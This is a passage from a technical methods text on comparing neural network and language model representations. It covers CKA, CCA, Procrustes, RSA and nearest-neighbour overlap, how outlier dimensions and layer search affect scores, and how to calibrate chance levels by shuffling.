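| Subtract the average vector | 1.00 | 0.00 | The average position, which CKA ignores anyway |
| Clip each dimension at 3 standard deviations | 1.00 | 0.00 | Rare extreme values |
| Clip all values at the 95th percentile | 0.16 | 0.84 | Differences among large values |
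| Give every dimension the same variance | 0.01 | 0.99 | The relative size of dimensions |
| Remove the largest dimension | 0.00 | 1.00 | Everything in that dimension |

Centring corrects cosine similarities for a direction shared by all the vectors, but it does not correct for a dimension with high variance. It does not change Euclidean distances, because it moves every point by the same amount.

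The two kinds of clipping have very different effects. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* limits the five most variable dimensions to 3 standard deviations, so a dimension with a standard deviation of 30 can still range from −90 to 90. This helps with rare spikes, but only partly, because the spikes also inflate the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues clip at the 95th percentile of absolute values. If that limit is set over all dimensions together, as in the table, it is about 2 and drastically shrinks the large dimension, whereas setting it separately for each dimension leaves the large one large.

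Giving every dimension the same variance has the opposite weakness, because a dimension that is almost all noise then counts as much as any other.

Chan and colleagues remove the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA. This is straightforward in their study, which compares a model with itself, because they can remove the same five columns from both matrices. With two different models, the researcher has to choose the columns separately for each, and removing the same number from both doesn't guarantee removing the same information.

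Dimensions with very large values may also matter to the model. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model to bring its hidden states closer to a larger one's at every layer. When they left the massive dimensions out of the training objective, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems ended at 5.6% instead of 11.3%. This makes it unsafe to treat those dimensions as noise, but it doesn't show that they belong in a similarity score, because training towards a target is different from measuring similarity.

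It is best to report scores both with and without the largest dimensions. If the two scores agree, the outliers don't matter for that comparison. If they differ, the next step is to find out what the removed dimensions track. Removing them is easy to justify if they follow token count or the presence of a start token, but if they separate French from English or code from prose, removing them changes what the score measures.

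### Why the correction must come before the table

All of these remedies change the vectors before the cosines are computed. Jeong first tried shifting and rescaling the finished table of cosines instead, which can't change its correlation with another table.

Suppose each entry x in the table becomes ax + b, with a greater than zero. The table's mean changes from M to aM + b, so each entry's difference from the mean is multiplied by a, as is the standard deviation. Correlation uses only the ratio of the two, so a cancels out and the correlation stays the same. Rank correlation doesn't change either, since the entries keep their order.

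Centring the vectors can change that order. Consider four texts with these vectors:

| Text | Vector | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | (0, 1) |
| B | (10, 6) | (0, 6) |
| C | (10, −1) | (0, −1) |
| D | (10, −6) | (0, −6) |

Before centring, A is closer to C (cosine 0.98) than to B (0.90). After centring, A points in the same direction as B (cosine 1) and in the opposite direction to C (−1). No single choice of a and b could turn the first table of cosines into the second, because it would have to reverse the order of these two pairs.

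Adjusting the finished table is still useful when the level of similarity matters, for example to check whether a cosine of 0.93 is above a model's background similarity.

A table built from token counts alone, with the entry 1/m + 1/n for two texts of m and n tokens, can show whether length is affecting a comparison. If this table correlates strongly with the squared distances in both models, length may explain some of the agreement between the models, and the comparison needs to be repeated on texts of equal length.

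## Choosing a similarity measure

Researchers usually choose a similarity measure by its invariances, but invariances don't fully determine the choice. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* points out that they also can't correct a poor choice of inputs.

### Six measures and their formulas

Let X and Y be matrices of representations, where row i of each matrix represents the same input, for n inputs in total. Researchers normally centre both matrices so that every column averages zero. Below, ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.

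Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the one before, and continues until no more pairs exist. With m pairs and correlations ρ₁ to ρₘ, the usual score is

CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m

A high CCA score means that the two representations, X and Y, contain much the same information, regardless of how much variance each direction has. Two variants are meant to reduce the influence of noise. SVCCA first drops the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough directions to explain 99% of the total. PWCCA keeps every direction but takes a weighted mean of the correlations, with more weight on directions that are prominent in X. Since the weights come only from X, swapping X and Y can change the score.

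Linear prediction fits a matrix B that turns X into Y as accurately as possible, and reports the share of Y's variance that the fit explains:

R² = 1 − min ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖²

Prediction is also asymmetric. It works well in only one direction when one model represents everything the other does and more.

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only a rotation or reflection Q, and measures the distance that remains after the best one. If both matrices have size 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2s, where

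s = ‖XᵀY‖₊ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

and ‖·‖₊ is the sum of a matrix's singular values (for a diagonal matrix with positive entries, just the sum of the diagonal). The number s is a similarity between 0 and 1. It answers whether the two clouds of points have the same shape.

Linear CKA compares the two tables of inner products between inputs, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, by treating each table as one long vector and taking the cosine between them. An equivalent formula uses the columns:

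CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between each pair of inputs in each representation, then correlates the two lists of distances. With Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, RSA tests whether pairs that are relatively close in one representation are also relatively close in the other.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores all but the k inputs nearest to each input. If N(i) is the set of neighbours of input i in X and M(i) the set in Y,

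overlap = average over i of |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

Some studies use the Jaccard version, which divides by the number of distinct inputs across both sets instead of by k. Two sets of 10 neighbours that share 5 score 0.50 by the formula above and 0.33 by Jaccard, so the two versions need different names.

### Four points, six answers

Let X be the four points (±1, ±2), and let Y be the same points with the first coordinate tripled. The points in X are the corners of a rectangle 2 wide and 4 high, and those in Y are the corners of one 6 wide and 4 high.

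| Point | X | Y | Nearest in X | Nearest in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | C | B |
| B | (1, −2) | (3, −2) | D | A |
| C | (−1, 2) | (−3, 2) | A | D |
| D | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) | B | C |

The measures give every kind of answer, from identical to nothing in common:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| CCA | 1.00 |
| Linear prediction, either direction | 1.00 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.87 |
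| Linear CKA | 0.62 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and Spearman correlation | 0.50 |
| Overlap of one nearest neighbour | 0 |

CCA is 1 because each column of X correlates perfectly with the matching column of Y, and the factor of three doesn't affect correlation. Linear prediction is also 1 because multiplying or dividing by three recovers one matrix from the other exactly.

Procrustes can't stretch anything, and here no rotation improves the fit. The two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 2 in X, and 3 and 2 in Y. When the axes already line up like this, the Procrustes similarity is the cosine between the two lists of standard deviations:

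(1 × 3 + 2 × 2) / (√5 × √13) = 7 / 8.06 = 0.87

CKA is the cosine between the lists of variances, (1, 4) and (9, 4):

(1 × 9 + 4 × 4) / (√17 × √97) = 25 / 40.6 = 0.62

For the tall and wide rectangles, CKA gives a similarity of 0.62 and Procrustes gives 0.87. CKA is lower because it squares the side lengths, which exaggerates the difference in shape. The higher Procrustes score doesn't mean the matrices are more similar, because the two measures score the same pair on different scales.

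RSA compares the distances between points. Each rectangle has three different distances, each occurring twice. In X they are 2 for the horizontal sides, 4 for the vertical sides and 4.47 for the diagonals. In Y they are 6, 4 and 7.21. The diagonals are longest in both, but the horizontal sides are shorter than the vertical sides in X and longer in Y, so the rank correlation is 0.50. Correlating the distances themselves instead of their ranks gives 0.04.

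The swap of sides also explains why the neighbour overlap is 0 when k = 1. Each point's nearest neighbour is at the other end of its short side, which is horizontal in X and vertical in Y. When k = 2, each point's neighbours are the two adjacent corners in both rectangles, so the overlap rises to 1. The choice of k won't usually matter this much in real data sets, which have far more than four points, but readers can't tell whether it matters if a study reports only one value.

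### What each measure ignores

The table lists which changes to one matrix leave each score the same. Y is the target matrix in linear prediction, and columns are centred where the standard method requires it.

| Measure | Shifting all points | Uniform scaling | Rotation | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same directions |
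| PWCCA | Yes | Yes | Of Y only | Of Y only |
| Linear prediction of Y from X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Of X only |
| Procrustes, rescaled to size 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes, not rescaled | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and Spearman | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSA, correlation distance and Spearman | No | Yes | No | No |
| Neighbour overlap, Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
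| Neighbour overlap, cosine without centring | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of these entries follow the tables in Kornblith and colleagues and in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, but three need explaining.

Stretching leaves the SVCCA score unchanged only if it doesn't change which directions SVCCA keeps. In the four-point example, the second coordinate accounts for 80% of the variance in X, and the first accounts for 69% of the variance in Y. At the usual 99% threshold, SVCCA keeps both coordinates and gives a similarity of 1. At an unrealistic threshold of 65%, it keeps only the second coordinate of X and the first of Y, which are uncorrelated, and gives a similarity of 0.

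RSA's invariances depend on the distance measure. Correlation distance, which Wu and Khosla use, is one minus the Pearson correlation, so it ignores each vector's average across columns. This removes the direction in which all columns increase equally, so a rotation can change the distances. The four-point example is an extreme case because its vectors have only two columns, and removing the average leaves one direction. RSA falls from 0.50 with Euclidean distance to −0.50 with correlation distance. In a model with thousands of columns, losing one direction normally changes little.

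Procrustes ignores overall size only if the researcher rescales both matrices first. This rescaling changed results a good deal in the ReSi benchmark.

### The argument about stretching

Much early work on neural networks used CCA or its variants, on the view that a measure should ignore every invertible linear map.

Kornblith and colleagues objected to CCA in 2019, partly because they had proved that it can't distinguish between full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as inputs. This rules out CCA for many comparisons of language models. For example, two random matrices with 1,000 rows (inputs) and 4,096 columns (dimensions) have canonical correlations that all equal 1. Linear prediction has the same problem when researchers score it on the inputs they used to fit it, but scoring it on held-out inputs avoids this.

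The other part of the objection is that training is sensitive to stretching, because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most. CCA ignores how much the data vary along each direction, so it gives the same score to a pair of networks that match only in the directions of most variation as to a pair that match only in the directions of least variation. Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA instead, and showed that it could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds, where the earlier measures failed.

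This is a good argument against measures that ignore all stretching, but it isn't a reason to choose CKA in particular. Procrustes and RSA with Euclidean distance also respond to stretching and ignore rotation.

### Testing measures against behaviour

A measure can have sensible invariances and still respond to the wrong things. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a representation can do, and only to those. They compared PWCCA, CKA and Procrustes on BERT, an early language model.

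One test compared BERT models that differed only in their random seed. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of a second model than from any other layer of the first. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes could distinguish layers that were at least four or five apart.

In a second test, Ding and colleagues deleted directions from the representation in BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with the lowest variance, until its distance from the original exceeded the distance between representations from two seeds. They also trained a linear probe to judge the sentiment of film reviews from the representation. The probe was 80% accurate before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

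| Measure | Directions deleted before the measure registered the change | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The formulas explain most of this. Deleting directions leaves a CKA with the original of

√(sum of squared variances kept / sum of all squared variances)

whereas the Procrustes similarity has the same form without the squares. Suppose one direction has variance 100 and a hundred others have variance 1 each. Deleting all hundred leaves CKA at 0.995 and Procrustes at 0.71.

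PWCCA was too sensitive to the random seed and CKA was not sensitive enough to lost information, while Procrustes fell between them. Ding and colleagues then built a benchmark of 30,480 examples that scores a measure by how well its distances correlate with differences in accuracy. Procrustes did consistently well, although on one set of models no measure beat chance.

The deletion test relies on a linear probe, which can amplify a low-variance direction by any amount. The model itself may not use that direction, and if it doesn't, CKA's insensitivity to it is less of a fault than the test makes it seem.

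### Moving a few points

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) looked for simple changes that lower CKA without affecting what a network can do. They drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube further from the other. The distances within each cube did not change, and the cubes stayed separate. CKA between the original and altered points fell below 0.2.

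Moving a single point can have a similar effect. Suppose two representations are identical except that one input's vector, originally of typical length, has been moved infinitely far away in one of them. Their theorem then gives a CKA of about √d / n, where d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 25, CKA is about 0.005.

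Davari and colleagues suggest using Procrustes alongside CKA. Procrustes has other merits, but it doesn't solve this problem. Under the formula for s, the same outlier lowers the Procrustes similarity to about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 inputs. Rank-based RSA is much less sensitive to an outlier because one input affects only 999 of the 499,500 pairwise distances.

They also retrained an image classifier to produce chosen patterns of CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. The original network was 85.9% accurate, a version whose layers all looked alike under CKA was 85.5% accurate, and one whose layers all looked different was 85.4% accurate. In other versions, the chart of CKA scores showed a carrot or a Christmas tree. One altered network that the researchers examined had produced its pattern by pushing part of one image class far from everything else.

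Ordinary models are not trained to manipulate their similarity scores, and Davari and colleagues accept that many studies never encounter these transformations. It is also reasonable for a measure of overall geometry to fall when half the points move far away, but the low score does not show that the networks work differently. Outliers are still a practical concern for language models, which produce extreme values known as massive activations without being trained to do so.

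Newer measures are designed to limit this influence. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Triplet Similarity Index (TSI), which measures how often two representations agree on whether the first of three inputs is closer to the second or to the third. In the four-point example, TSI is 0.67 because the order of distances in the two rectangles differs only in which side is shorter.

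When Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the inputs far away, TSI stayed at about 0.94, while CKA and neighbour overlap fell almost to zero. The drop in neighbour overlap is surprising for a local measure. It happened because their version found neighbours by inner product, so a very long vector could become a neighbour of a large share of the inputs. Using Euclidean distance avoids this. TSI also takes little compute to estimate. By their formula, about 18,400 random triplets give the score for a data set to within 0.01, with 95% probability, however many inputs there are.

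### Shared invariances, different rankings

In 2023, Klabunde and colleagues made one of the first comparisons of language models with about 7 billion parameters. They took the last token's vector at the last layer for 11 models on Winogrande, a set of commonsense questions, and for 13 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They scored every pair of models with four measures: Procrustes, Jaccard neighbour overlap, the average cosine after rotating one representation to fit the other, and the size of the difference between the two models' tables of pairwise similarities.

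All four measures are unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, yet their scores for the model pairs had an average rank correlation of only 0.35 on Winogrande, compared with 0.65 on HumanEval. On Winogrande, Procrustes and neighbour overlap gave unusual scores to Falcon, while the other two measures gave unusual scores to GPT-J and OPT. Procrustes and the difference between tables disagreed on Winogrande but gave very similar patterns on HumanEval, so we can't sort the measures into groups that agree on both tasks.

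Klabunde and colleagues suspect that a few dimensions with very large values mask other differences in cosine-based measures. The models are now old, so the particular rankings are unreliable. The disagreement between measures is the more lasting result because it doesn't depend on how recent the models are.

### The ReSi benchmark

These studies each tested only a few measures. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 in *ReSi*, a benchmark that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. They used language models, image models, and graph models, which work on networks such as citations between papers. They built groups of models for which they could argue in advance which pairs should be more alike.

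1. Accuracy. Models trained with different seeds should be less similar when their accuracies differ more.
2. Outputs. The same models should be less similar when their individual predictions differ more.
3. Random labels. Models trained on correct labels should resemble each other more than they resemble models trained to memorise random labels.
4. Shortcuts. Models trained on data with an artificial clue to the answer should group by how reliable the clue was.
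5. Augmentation. Models should group by how much the researchers altered their training inputs.
6. Layers. Layers of one model should be less similar when they are further apart.

The researchers fine-tuned three language models to classify sentences: BERT, its variant ALBERT, and SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model that generates text. The table gives results for BERT on film reviews. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other rows show how well the scores distinguish same-group pairs from mixed pairs, with 1 for perfect separation.

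| Test | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Neighbours (Jaccard) | PWCCA | Best of the 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0.35, difference in uniformity |
| Outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 | −0.32 | 0.56, neighbour ranks |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.99, cosine after rotation |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.64, three neighbour measures |
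| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.62, distance correlation |
| Layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00, PWCCA |

No measure was best on every test. Even for this one model and data set, the winning measure in each of five of the six tests did badly or only moderately on some other test. The measure that did best on accuracy compares how evenly each representation spreads its points, and it reached only 0.35. PWCCA ordered the layers perfectly but was among the worst measures on most other tests. This fits with what Ding and colleagues found, since the layer test stays within one model and so doesn't test PWCCA across seeds.

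CKA wasn't best on any test in the table, but it ranked first for language across all the tests, models and data sets, apparently because it seldom did very badly. It ranked eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. Procrustes always ranked in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA didn't stand out.

How good a score is on the random labels, shortcuts and augmentation tests depends on the number of groups. With five models per group, a measure that assigned similarities at random would score about 0.44 if there were two groups and 0.17 if there were five. A score of 0.38 would therefore be below chance with two groups but well above it with five.

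Rescaling also affected the results. Two versions of Procrustes differ only in whether they rescale both matrices to the same overall size. On random labels, the rescaled version scored 0.49 and the other 0.86. The overall size of BERT's vectors evidently carried information about memorisation, which rescaling removed. On the layer test, the rescaled version scored higher, 0.99 to 0.89.

Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models. Distance correlation resembles CKA but starts from tables of distances, which it centres by row and by column. In the four-point example it gives 0.78. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, reran the ReSi tests with a new measure that uses only near neighbours. Their measure did best on images, but CKA still clearly did best on language. This is encouraging for CKA but isn't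 strong independent evidence, because the rerun used the same tests, only BERT and ALBERT, and only one language data set.

These tests also differ greatly from a comparison of Llama with Qwen, because the models within each test share an architecture and differ in their seed or training. ReSi also almost always uses the final hidden layer. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test another measure, explains that this layer feeds directly into the classifier, which ties the tests to the model's behaviour. A measure that works on this layer may do worse in the middle of a large model, where outlier dimensions are often most extreme. I would still give ReSi more weight than any single invariance argument, because it checks measures against models whose differences we know something about.

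### Twelve measures called CKA

A recommendation to use CKA also doesn't specify a single computation. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, collected the code for CKA from five research projects and needed 12 different names so that programs with the same name always gave the same result.

The programs differed in the kernel, the estimator, and the form of the result. The kernel is the formula for the similarity between two inputs. Linear CKA uses the inner product. The common alternative, the RBF kernel, is exp(−distance² / 2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The estimator determines how the program combines the two tables and whether it corrects for having few inputs. Some programs return the CKA score, and others return the corresponding angle, for which 0 means identical.

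The four-point example shows how much this can matter. All the numbers below are legitimate values of "CKA" for the same X and Y.

| Kernel | Estimator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Standard | 0.62 |
| Linear | Standard, reported as an angle | 52° |
| Linear | Centres the tables, then omits the diagonal | 0.36 |
| Linear | Unbiased | 0.18 |
| RBF, bandwidth equal to the median distance | Standard | 0.63 |
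| RBF, bandwidth 0.2 times the median distance | Standard | 1.00 |

The three linear estimators differ in how they treat each input's similarity to itself. These self-similarities make up a quarter of the entries in a similarity table for four inputs. The estimators' results converge as the number of inputs grows well beyond the number of dimensions. Studies of language models often have fewer inputs than dimensions, so the choice of estimator can still greatly affect their results, especially the chance level.

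The score of 1.00 in the last row comes from a bandwidth so small that each point is similar only to itself, which makes both tables almost the same whatever the points look like. As the bandwidth σ grows, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* therefore uses RBF CKA with σ = 0.2 as its local measure and linear CKA as its global one. With σ = 0.4, results for how consistent similarities were across data sets correlated strongly with those from linear CKA.

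Cloos and colleagues also compared the variants on 100 pairs of artificial data sets, made by adding different amounts of noise to a matrix of 40 inputs and 20 columns. No simple conversion turned one variant's scores into another's. A CKA score of 0.8 reported without the kernel, bandwidth and estimator therefore can't be compared with another study's 0.7. RSA scores also can't be compared without the distance formula, nor neighbour overlap scores without k.

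### From question to measure

It is easier to choose a measure after writing down what a high score should mean.

| Question | Measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| How much of Y can a linear map recover from X? | Linear prediction, in both directions | Score it on inputs left out of the fit |
| Do the same features exist in both, whatever their size? | SVCCA | Use many more inputs than the directions it keeps, and report the threshold |
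| Do the two clouds of points have the same shape? | Procrustes | Check for outliers, and state whether you rescaled |
| Do the directions with the most variance agree? | Linear CKA | Name the variant, and repeat without the largest dimensions |
| Do both models order pairs of inputs alike, from close to distant? | RSA with Spearman correlation, or TSI | State the distance formula |
| Do inputs have the same close neighbours? | Neighbour overlap | Report several values of k, and keep the number of inputs fixed |

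Someone who wants to move a steering direction from one model to another needs a linear map between them, so linear prediction is the natural choice, and a high neighbour overlap would be of little use. Neighbour overlap is more relevant to whether two search models would return similar documents. For clustering models or drawing a map of them, Procrustes has an advantage because its distances obey the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. One minus CKA doesn't guarantee this, but the angle version of CKA does.

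Some questions need more specialised tools. Neighbourhood-weighted RSA measures agreement among close inputs separately from agreement among distant ones, and subspace and graph measures can show how one model's representation changes from layer to layer.

### The case against reporting only one

If X and Y were two language models, a researcher who used only CCA would report that they were identical, while one who compared only nearest neighbours would report that they had nothing in common. Both calculations would be correct. A reader with both scores could tell that the representations hold the same information at different scales.

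When CKA is high and neighbour overlap is low, the models may separate inputs into the same broad groups but arrange the inputs within each group differently. Soares and colleagues give an example with two distant clusters, where shuffling the points within one cluster leaves CKA close to 1. When CKA is low but rank-based RSA is high, a few extreme inputs are the likely reason, and they are worth identifying.

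Measures used together should differ in what they ignore. CKA, Procrustes and RSA have much in common, and they ranked 27 representations almost identically on vowels, so agreement among them adds less evidence than it seems to. Wu and Khosla check their RSA results with Procrustes and linear prediction, and linear prediction is the more independent check. Usama and Chang use linear CKA as their main measure and add SVCCA and the overlap of five nearest neighbours, which covers a wider range of questions.

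A researcher who uses six measures has six chances to find the desired result, and the measures disagree often enough to make it tempting to report them selectively. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by choosing the main measure before seeing any scores and publishing the others regardless of the results. The extra measures need little computation once the vectors are on disk, since running the models usually takes the most.

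## Finding the chance level and matching layers

The chance level, or null baseline, is rarely zero. With 1,024 inputs, ordinary linear CKA is about 0.80 for two sets of random vectors with 4,096 dimensions and about 0.43 for two sets with 768 dimensions. Wide models can therefore look more alike than narrow ones just because they are wider. The chance overlap of ten nearest neighbours is about 0.01 at either width. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers raises the chance level further.

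### Where the chance level comes from

In CKA, the diagonal of each table of inner products holds each input's inner product with itself. These values are positive in every model, which is enough to make unrelated tables look alike.

Suppose both representations contain independent random values with variance 1, for n inputs in d dimensions. Each diagonal entry is then about d. The other entries are positive or negative at random, and their squares average d. If we multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products, the off-diagonal products cancel out on average, but the n diagonal products contribute d² each. Within one table, the sum of squares is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from the rest. So

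CKA by chance ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

If the widths differ, the chance level is the geometric mean of the chance levels for the two widths, or 0.59 for 768 and 4,096 dimensions. The chance level falls slowly as inputs are added. At 4,096 dimensions, lowering it to 0.05 takes about 78,000 inputs.

Greater width also inflates the scores of representations that are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs and a fixed true similarity, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows. In their idealised setting, the expected score is about b + (1 − b)c, where b is the chance level and c is the true CKA, meaning its value with unlimited inputs. A true CKA of 0.25 would give an expected score of 0.85 at 4,096 dimensions and 0.57 at 768.

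Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact version that also covers real hidden states, which vary mostly along a few directions. If we shuffle the inputs of one model at random, the average CKA over all shuffles is

√(p₁p₂) / (n − 1), where p = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

and the v's are the variances along a representation's principal directions. The number p, called the participation ratio, measures the effective dimension. It is 100 for 100 equal directions and close to 1 when a single direction dominates. In the Qwen3-8B layer where two directions carried 98% of the variance, p can be at most about 2, which gives a chance level of only 0.002 with 1,024 inputs.

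The chance level therefore differs between layers of the same model, and it changes when the researcher preprocesses the vectors. In the earlier example, where both models have 100 ordinary dimensions and one dimension with variance 900, removing the large dimension raises the chance level from about 0.001 to 0.09. It makes sense to calculate the chance level after all the preprocessing.

The chance level for neighbour overlap is simpler. If two representations are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in the first has a k/(n − 1) probability of being among the input's k neighbours in the second. The expected overlap is therefore the same fraction, 10/1,023 in the example above, and it doesn't depend on the width of the representations.

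The chance level depends on the number of inputs, which complicates the finding in *Back into Plato's Cave* that agreement between vision and language models collapses in large collections. When Shi and colleagues went from 256 captioned images to 16,384, the median overlap of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from about 2 times chance to 14 times. Adding inputs also makes the test stricter, because each input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it. Keeping k/n, the ratio of neighbours to inputs, fixed avoids most of this problem. At the same k/n, median scores for k = 100 were within 4% of those for k = 10.

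Among other measures, the chance level of Procrustes rose with width in simulations by Gröger and colleagues, while that of RSA stayed near zero. RSA leaves out the diagonal of the distance matrix, and its correlation step subtracts the average distance.

### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA removes the diagonal as well. Let K and L be the two tables of inner products with their diagonals set to zero, and let

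H(K, L) = [S₁ + S₂ / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S₃ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

S₁ is the sum of the products of matching entries. S₂ is the total of K times the total of L. For S₃, we multiply each input's row total in K by its row total in L, then add up the results. S₂ and S₃ do the centring without bringing the diagonal back. The score is

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L))

The average score over all shuffles is exactly zero, and the standard deviation is √(2/(n(n − 3))) for n inputs, or 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Neither number depends on the width. Individual scores can be slightly negative.

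*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA is very sensitive to the number of columns, while debiased CKA correctly shows no similarity. Wang and colleagues found that adding random noise to a model's vectors raised the ordinary CKA between those vectors and an image model's. The noise probably raised the chance level by spreading the variance over more directions.

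Running debiased CKA on shuffled pairs is still a useful check on the code. This control gave a CKA of at most 0.00054 in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which uses 25,000 inputs.

Debiasing corrects the zero point, but scores above zero still contain some error. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) reports that CKA has no unbiased estimator and proposes a distance that keeps the scale of the representations. This complicates comparisons between language models, whose representations can differ in scale by several orders of magnitude.

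Brain researchers also face a bias in the opposite direction. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) shows that recording only a few neurons makes CKA underestimate the similarity of the full populations. All of a language model's dimensions are available, so this bias matters only if the researcher keeps a random subset of them.

### Which layers to compare

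A 16-layer model and an 80-layer model have 1,280 pairs of layers, and usually nobody knows in advance which should match. Many studies compute a score for every pair and report the highest.

This maximum rises with the number of pairs, even if the models are unrelated. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for two 12-layer models and 3.7 for two 80-layer models. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real increase is smaller.

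This matters more with fewer inputs. With 1,024 inputs, 3.7 standard deviations of debiased CKA is only 0.005, but with 20, a realistic number when each row represents a whole task, it is about 0.28. For ordinary CKA, the search is also biased towards layers with a high chance level, whatever the sample size.

The speech study *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* measured how much choosing the best layer affects results. Each pre-trained model had many candidate layers, while each baseline had only one. Judging by a comparison at matched relative depth, 46% of the reported margin over the baselines came from choosing each model's best layer. None of the 32 paired comparisons held up at matched depth. In a second test, on computer-generated images, raw pixels beat all three trained vision models at matched depth.

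Some layers may represent vowels better than the layer at the matched depth, so luck may not account for all of that 46%. To separate real differences from luck, a researcher can choose the layer using half of the inputs and score it on the other half.

There are three common ways to turn a grid of layer scores into one number:

| Summary | What it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Does any layer of one model match any layer of the other? | Rises with the number of pairs searched |
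| Average over all pairs | How alike are the layers in general? | Mixes early layers with late ones |
| Average at matched relative depth | Do the models agree at the same stage? | The same fraction of the depth may not be the same stage |

The average over all layer pairs involves no search, but it depends on the number of layers. Suppose we compare a model with an exact copy of itself, and any two different layers have a similarity of 0.5. The average is 0.63 for a 4-layer model and 0.52 for a 32-layer model. Matching layers by relative depth gives 1 in both cases.

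Matching layers by relative depth is therefore the best default. For example, layer 4 of a 16-layer model is paired with layer 20 of an 80-layer model. Because models may reach the same stage at different depths, a researcher can also search a small window around the matched depth, using the same number of candidates for every pair of models. The full grid of layer comparisons belongs in an appendix.

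### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and layer search with one procedure, which works for any similarity measure:

1. Fix the whole analysis, including the measure and the rule for combining layers. Choose a significance level α, usually 0.05, and a number of shuffles K.
2. Compute the final score T on the real data, for example the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
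3. Put the inputs of the second model in a random order. Use the same order for every layer.
4. Recompute all the layer pairs and combine them by the same rule.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are K shuffled scores.
6. Sort the K shuffled scores together with T. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. For 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, this is the 191st of 201.
7. Report the calibrated score, (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ. (For a measure with a maximum other than 1, that maximum replaces the 1.)
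8. Report the p-value, (1 + the number of shuffled scores at or above T) / (K + 1).

On the calibrated score, 1 still means a perfect match, and 0 means no more similarity than chance. In the idealised example, a true CKA of 0.25 was measured as 0.85, with a chance level of 0.80. Calibration recovers the true value: (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

Step 3 uses the same shuffled order for all layers because a model's layers resemble each other. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy that resemblance and make the many scores in the search nearly independent, so the threshold would be too high.

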